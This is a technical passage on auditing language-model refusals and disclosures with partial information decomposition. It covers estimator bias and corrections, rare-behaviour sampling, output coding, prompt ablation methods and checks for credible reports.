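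RISE gives no credit for redundant information. Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact copies of an instruction both score zero, and they present this as a strength because repetition shouldn't increase importance. Leave-one-out also gives both instructions zero when either one suffices. If those two instructions were the only parts of the input that mattered, an auditor using RISE would see a score of zero for every part.

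The experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019. One test, with 30 examples, compared the effect of removing the two highest-scoring parts of the input with that of removing the two lowest. The average difference was 3.79 for both RISE and leave-one-out, with identical standard deviations, and −3.15 for attention. Another test, with 20 examples, measured how the methods handle duplicated text. Attention scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and perturbation 0.73, where lower is better. These results give no evidence that conditional information predicts the effects of ablation better than ablation itself does.

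In another example, ablation gave 92% of the importance to the user's question and RISE gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues treat the ablation result as an error, since a model without a question can't give a sensible answer whatever the context contains. But deleting the question does change the response. An auditor who wants to know how the question's wording or subject affects the response should replace it with another question.

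A decisive test could use the study design from the previous section. It should include cases where one part determines the output, where either of two parts is enough, where both are needed, and where the output depends on whether two parts match. The auditor would run all eight combinations and split the wordings in half.

The auditor would use the first half to calculate leave-one-out scores, Shapley values with interaction indices, regression weights, averaged PID atoms and pointwise PID values, with the same number of runs for each method. The second half would show how much replacing each part and each pair of parts changes the refusal rate. Because some scores are in bits and others in probabilities, the auditor would train a simple model on some of the cases to convert every method's scores into predicted changes, then measure the error of those predictions on the remaining cases.

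The comparison also needs to include the table of eight refusal rates from the first half. Every method here summarises all or part of that table, so with enough runs none can predict better than the table does. To justify using PID, we would have to show that its atoms summarise the table better than Shapley values and interaction indices do, or that they help when there are too many parts to run every combination. The constructed cases suggest that averaged atoms will fail the first requirement whenever the direction of an effect matters, though pointwise values have a better chance of meeting it.

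## What limits the estimates

Such a comparison depends on how accurately the auditor can estimate the atoms from a limited number of runs. Some errors are specific to an estimator, but others come from the data, the coding of the output or the way the auditor removes part of a prompt, and changing the estimator doesn't get rid of those.

### Sampling bias

Suppose an auditor combines 20 system prompts with 20 user turns and runs each of the 400 pairs ten times. The model refuses at random half the time, regardless of either part, so the true value of every atom is zero. But only about a quarter of the pairs will show exactly five refusals. One pair might show eight and another three, and these chance differences make the prompt look informative.

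*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the standard first-order formula for the average error. For a source with r values, an output with s values and n runs, the estimated mutual information is too high by about

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits.

Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high because estimates of entropy tend to be too low. Chance makes the counts in a sample less even than the true probabilities, so the entropy of a variable with r values, estimated from n samples, is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. Mutual information is the entropy of the source plus the entropy of the output, minus their joint entropy. If the source has r values and the output has s, the pair has rs possible values, so the joint entropy is underestimated the most, and subtracting it inflates the result.

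With 4,000 runs, the information estimate for each prompt part alone, which has 20 values, is expected to be 0.003 bits too high. The estimate for the pair, which has 400 values, is expected to be 0.072 bits too high. Any nonnegative decomposition would then assign at least 0.065 bits to synergy, about 90% of the total. An auditor would want to report a system prompt that moves the refusal rate from 40% to 60%, but that effect provides 0.03 bits, less than half the false synergy.

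Repeating the audit would not expose the error, because the spurious joint information would typically vary by only about 0.005 bits between repeats. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) found the same pattern when measuring information in neural networks. The uncorrected estimates varied by 0.148 bits between random seeds where the bias was small, but by only 0.025 bits where it was largest. The first-order correction also failed on those sparse data, giving values as low as −3.2 bits. The negative values at least made that failure obvious, while the other three corrections in the comparison failed without an obvious sign.

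Lorenz and colleagues developed two bias corrections for tables. Quadratic extrapolation recalculates the atoms on halves and quarters of the data, then fits a curve to estimate their values for an infinite sample. Shuffle subtraction, which they also use for Gaussian data, shuffles the outputs among runs, recalculates the atoms and subtracts the results from the original estimates. Extrapolation tends to leave synergy slightly too high. Shuffling tends to leave it slightly too low, because shuffled data contain no information and so have more bias than data that contain some. An auditor can therefore treat the two results as rough bounds on synergy. A weighted combination of the two corrections worked best. By the rule of thumb from the section on tables, the corrections are reliable for this audit only with more than 3,200 runs, so 4,000 is just enough.

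In three datasets of real neuron recordings, the uncorrected estimates of synergy exceeded the corrected ones by about 60%, 200% and 800%. In two of the datasets, the uncorrected estimates wrongly put synergy above redundancy.

An easier remedy is to use fewer categories. If the auditor only wants to know whether it matters that a system prompt forbids a subject and that a user asks about it, they can code each part as one of two versions. The 400 pairs become four combinations, and the expected excess falls to 0.0005 bits. Adding a third part with 20 versions has the opposite effect, because it makes 8,000 combinations, twice as many as there are runs.

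Corrected estimates can be negative when the true value is near zero. Venkatesh and colleagues saw this with their Gaussian correction and added a step to prevent it. If an auditor sets every negative estimate to zero and then averages over many models, the average will be positive even if none of the models uses the prompt, so it is better to average first.

### Rare outcomes

A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has an entropy of 0.081 bits, and the atoms can't add up to more than that. At one run in 10,000, the limit is 0.0015 bits. Small atoms therefore don't show that the prompt has little influence, since the prompt may fully determine when the behaviour occurs. An auditor should report each atom both in bits and as a share of the output's entropy.

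Sampling bias is larger relative to the output's entropy when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model discloses confidential details in 1% of runs, whichever of the 400 input pairs it receives. With ten runs per pair, the estimated joint information would average about 0.035 bits, more than 40% of the output's entropy, although the true value is zero.

The first-order formula predicts 0.072 bits, so subtracting it would overcorrect. *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, which extends this correction to O-information, points out that the correction requires enough data to observe each outcome many times. The Panzeri–Treves variant uses the number of possible outcomes for each prompt. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) warns that counting only observed outcomes gives too low a number. In this example, about 90% of the pairs would show no disclosure in ten runs, and the correction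 would be only 0.007 bits. Shuffling does better because the shuffled data contain the same small number of disclosures.

The obvious response to a rare behaviour is to oversample it, but this changes the quantity that the auditor measures. In the following constructed example, a model discloses details only if the system prompt lacks a confidentiality rule and an email asks for them. Each condition holds in 10% of real conversations, independently of the other. These are the BROJA atoms in bits for three test sets:

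| Test set | Output entropy | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| Each condition in half of the runs | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Equal numbers of runs with and without disclosure | 1 | 0.774 | 0.226 |

Synergy is 58% of the information at the real frequencies, 62% when the auditor balances the inputs and 23% when they balance the outputs. Balancing the outputs creates a correlation between the sources, because both conditions hold in every run with a disclosure and usually neither holds in the others.

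If the auditor balanced the inputs, they can recover the original quantity by weighting the disclosure rates by the inputs' real frequencies, as in the earlier example with several test sets. If they kept every disclosure but only one in 99 of the other runs, they should count each of the other runs they kept 99 times.

Some behaviours are rare even for a fixed prompt, because the model generates text partly by chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

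So many samples are expensive, and Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They change the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from this altered model, and weight each response by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

Averaging the weights over all responses, with harmless responses counted as zero, estimates how often the original model would produce a harmful one. Unlike simple oversampling, this doesn't change the quantity being measured. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) had already used importance sampling on small models, for outputs that were rare because the inputs that caused them were rare.

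An auditor could use these estimates in place of the counts in a PID table, but would need access to the model's activations and token probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Random errors in the estimates would be smaller than errors in the counts, but they would still differ between prompts and so look like information.

### High-dimensional prompts and responses

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, that bound will then be no higher than

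2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, even if the true value is much larger.

You can't tell from a sample whether a variable has a very large set of possible values or an even larger one. If N draws contain no repeats, the variable might have a few times N² equally likely values or infinitely many. A method that must be right in both cases can't guarantee that the entropy is higher than that of the smaller set, which is roughly 2 ln N. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to any guaranteed lower bound on it.

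With 4,000 runs, the most mutual information that can be guaranteed is about 31 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take around 90 trillion runs. InfoNCE, a common neural estimator, also has a ceiling: it can't give an estimate above the logarithm of its batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. These limits matter if the target is an embedding of the whole response, which could share hundreds of bits with the prompt. They don't restrict an audit of refusals, because a yes/no output can carry at most 1 bit.

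Even with a yes/no target, prompts that never recur can seem to determine a random output, as in the earlier example with 1,000 different embeddings. The auditor has to repeat prompts or assume that similar prompts lead to similar outputs.

*Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (Hernández and Samengo, 2019) presents a method for cases where one variable has many values, such as the prompt, and the other has few, such as whether the model refuses. Suppose the model refuses half the time overall. Two runs of the same prompt will always agree if the prompt determines the output, but only half the time if the prompt is irrelevant. The method uses such repeats to estimate how widely refusal rates vary between prompts, and from that the mutual information. It had very low bias in the paper's tests, even with few repeats.

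An auditor could use it to estimate the information from each prompt part and from the pair, as long as some complete pairs occur more than once. These three estimates are enough to calculate the decomposition with the minimum rule, but not with BROJA.

The alternative is to assume some similarity between prompts, as neural estimators do. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) found that this can work if the two variables are related through only a few underlying dimensions, and got reliable estimates for 500-dimensional variables from as few as 256 samples. This is encouraging for refusals, which may depend mostly on a few features, such as the subject of the question and the policy in force. The procedure also repeats the estimate on subsets of the data. If the estimate changes steadily with sample size, the procedure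 extrapolates to correct the bias. Otherwise, it flags the estimate as unreliable.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared nearest-neighbour, neural and diffusion-based estimators on data whose true mutual information is known. Each type beat the others on some tests, so an auditor needs to test an estimator on data that resemble their own before choosing it.

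### Coding the output

An auditor usually has to reduce free text to categories before decomposing it. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* avoids this by using multiple-choice questions. It argues that results from clustered open-ended answers might reflect the clustering rather than the model. Refusals and disclosures are rarely multiple-choice answers, so a safety audit can't avoid the problem this way.

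The threshold for a yes/no category can change the decomposition. Angell and colleagues use an automated judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. Suppose responses to harmless questions score 0, while responses to harmful questions score 0.5 under a strict system prompt and 1 under a lenient one. With a threshold of 0.75, a response counts as harmful only if the question is harmful and the system prompt is lenient. If each condition holds independently in half of the runs, BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the output depend only on the question, which then has 1 bit of unique information. An auditor should repeat the decomposition with more than one threshold, or keep the middle score as a separate category.

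Random mistakes by the judge hide information, but mistakes that depend on the prompt can make an input look informative when it isn't. Suppose a model never refuses, but the judge mislabels 20% of its answers to medical questions as refusals, perhaps because they contain so many warnings. If half of the questions are medical, the user turn appears to provide 0.108 bits about refusal. The auditor can check for this by having people label a sample of responses for each version of each prompt part, then comparing the judge's error rates between versions. Hiding the prompt from the judge may also help, although some responses are impossible to classify without it.

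Models that reason at length before answering raise another difficulty. If a model answers immediately with "A" or "B", the auditor can read the probability of each option directly. If it reasons first, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) P(answer | prompt, reasoning).

Computing the exact probability of an answer would require summing over every possible reasoning text, and there are far too many. Reading off the answer probabilities after a single text doesn't solve this, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. A model that refuses a request half the time would show a refusal probability close to 0 or 1, depending on which reasoning the auditor sampled. Forcing the model to answer without reasoning would give exact probabilities, but for a different behaviour.

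The auditor therefore has to sample complete responses, which brings back sampling bias. For an evenly split output and many prompts, the first-order formula predicts about 0.036 bits of spurious information with 20 responses per prompt and 0.007 bits with 100.

### Removing part of the prompt

Some methods run the model without the system prompt to find out what the user turn reveals by itself. They can delete it or replace it with neutral text, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or with noise. Even if the noise is matched to real embeddings, as in the study of images and questions, a sequence of random vectors is unlike any text or image the model saw in training.

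The information that the user turn alone provides depends on its average refusal rate across the system prompts in the test set. An auditor can measure this rate by running the same user turn with many real system prompts (resampling), so partial information decomposition (PID) doesn't require removing any part of the input.

The medical chatbot shows how much the choice can matter. It refuses only if the system prompt is restrictive and the question is medical. The two conditions are independent, and each holds in half of the runs. We assume that the chatbot answers medical questions when it has no system prompt or a neutral one, and that it doesn't refuse when the user turn is missing or is just a greeting.

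| Method | Refusal rate for a medical question "alone" | Information from each part | Redundancy (BROJA) | Synergy (BROJA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or neutral text | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.811 |
| Resampled text | 50% | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.5 |

Only the second row is the decomposition of the test set. The first row uses runs that aren't in the test set, and it turns all the redundancy into synergy.

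An auditor can test for this error by averaging the refusal rates for the user turns alone over all user turns. The average must equal the overall refusal rate, which is 25% here, or the estimates are wrong. Resampling gives 25%, while deletion gives 0%. The same test works for noise or blank text, though estimates that pass it can still be wrong.

Resampling needs more runs and can combine parts that don't belong together, such as a law firm's system prompt and a document about cake recipes. If the parts are correlated in the data the auditor wants to describe, the auditor should draw only system prompts that occur with the kind of user turn in question.

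Deletion is still the right method for a company that wants to know what would happen if it dropped a rule. Neutral text is useful when deletion would leave a broken sentence or an empty message, but no text is neutral for every purpose. For example, "You are a helpful assistant" may make a model more willing to answer, so trying several replacements is worthwhile. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared deletion, neutral text and resampling in a PID of a language model's prompt.

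### Checks for a credible report

An auditor should first run the whole analysis on systems with known answers. Foresti and colleagues make realistic tests by pairing real images in ways that fix the true mutual information. An auditor can similarly keep the real prompts and replace the model's outputs with simulated ones, such as a coin flip, a copy of one part's version, or the AND or exclusive-or of two parts. The simulation should match the real audit in its number of prompts and runs and its rate of labelling errors. If the coin flip produces 0.07 bits of synergy, the auditor should not trust an estimate of 0.07 bits in the real results.

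An auditor can make a baseline by shuffling the real outputs among runs, but the choice of runs determines what the baseline tests. Shuffling among all runs removes every relation between prompt and output. To test whether the system prompt adds anything to the user turn, the auditor should shuffle outputs only among runs with the same user turn. This preserves the information that the user turn alone gives about the output, and removes the system prompt's unique information and the synergy.

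Lorenz and colleagues had an even better baseline in one dataset, which included brain activity from before a stimulus appeared. That activity can't contain information about the stimulus, yet the uncorrected estimates showed some, and the corrections removed it. An auditor could run a similar check by including in the decomposition a feature that the model never receives, such as a random label assigned to each system prompt.

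The report also needs intervals that reflect the choice of prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Suppose each version of a system prompt has ten wordings, and the auditor runs each wording 200 times. If the model always refuses under half of the wordings and never under the rest, the standard error of the refusal rate is about 16 percentage points, and running each wording more times would not reduce it. Treating the 2,000 runs as independent would give a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

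To get realistic intervals, the auditor can repeatedly sample wordings at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each wording together, and recalculate the atoms for each sample. To test whether two versions of a system prompt differ, the auditor should likewise shuffle the version labels among wordings rather than among runs. Otherwise, ordinary differences between wordings can look like a difference between versions.

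The auditor should report at least two redundancy measures. Riedl and Rosas describe a good precedent, an experiment in which groups of agents guessed numbers. The analysis includes two redundancy measures, several bias corrections, and a null model that accounts for each series' relation to its own past.

Van Santen and colleagues give a range of possible synergy values that covers every nonnegative measure. The lower end is the amount by which the joint information exceeds the sum of the two single-source informations, or zero if it doesn't. The upper end is the synergy given by the minimum rule. For the medical chatbot, the range is 0.189 to 0.5 bits. If the lower end is clearly above zero after bias correction, the claim that there is some synergy holds for all of these measures. The correction is essential because, without it, the coin-flip model from the start of this section has a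 lower end of 0.065 bits.

They also distinguish synergy that can arise from pairwise relations from synergy that needs a three-way interaction. They do this with a standard likelihood-ratio test that compares the data with the most random distribution that has the same three pairwise tables. The synergy in the cooking and coding chatbot needs a three-way interaction. If each prompt part separately raises or lowers a model's log-odds of refusal, no three-way interaction is needed, even though the minimum rule usually gives such a model positive synergy. An auditor who claims that a model responds to the combination of two instructions should include this test.
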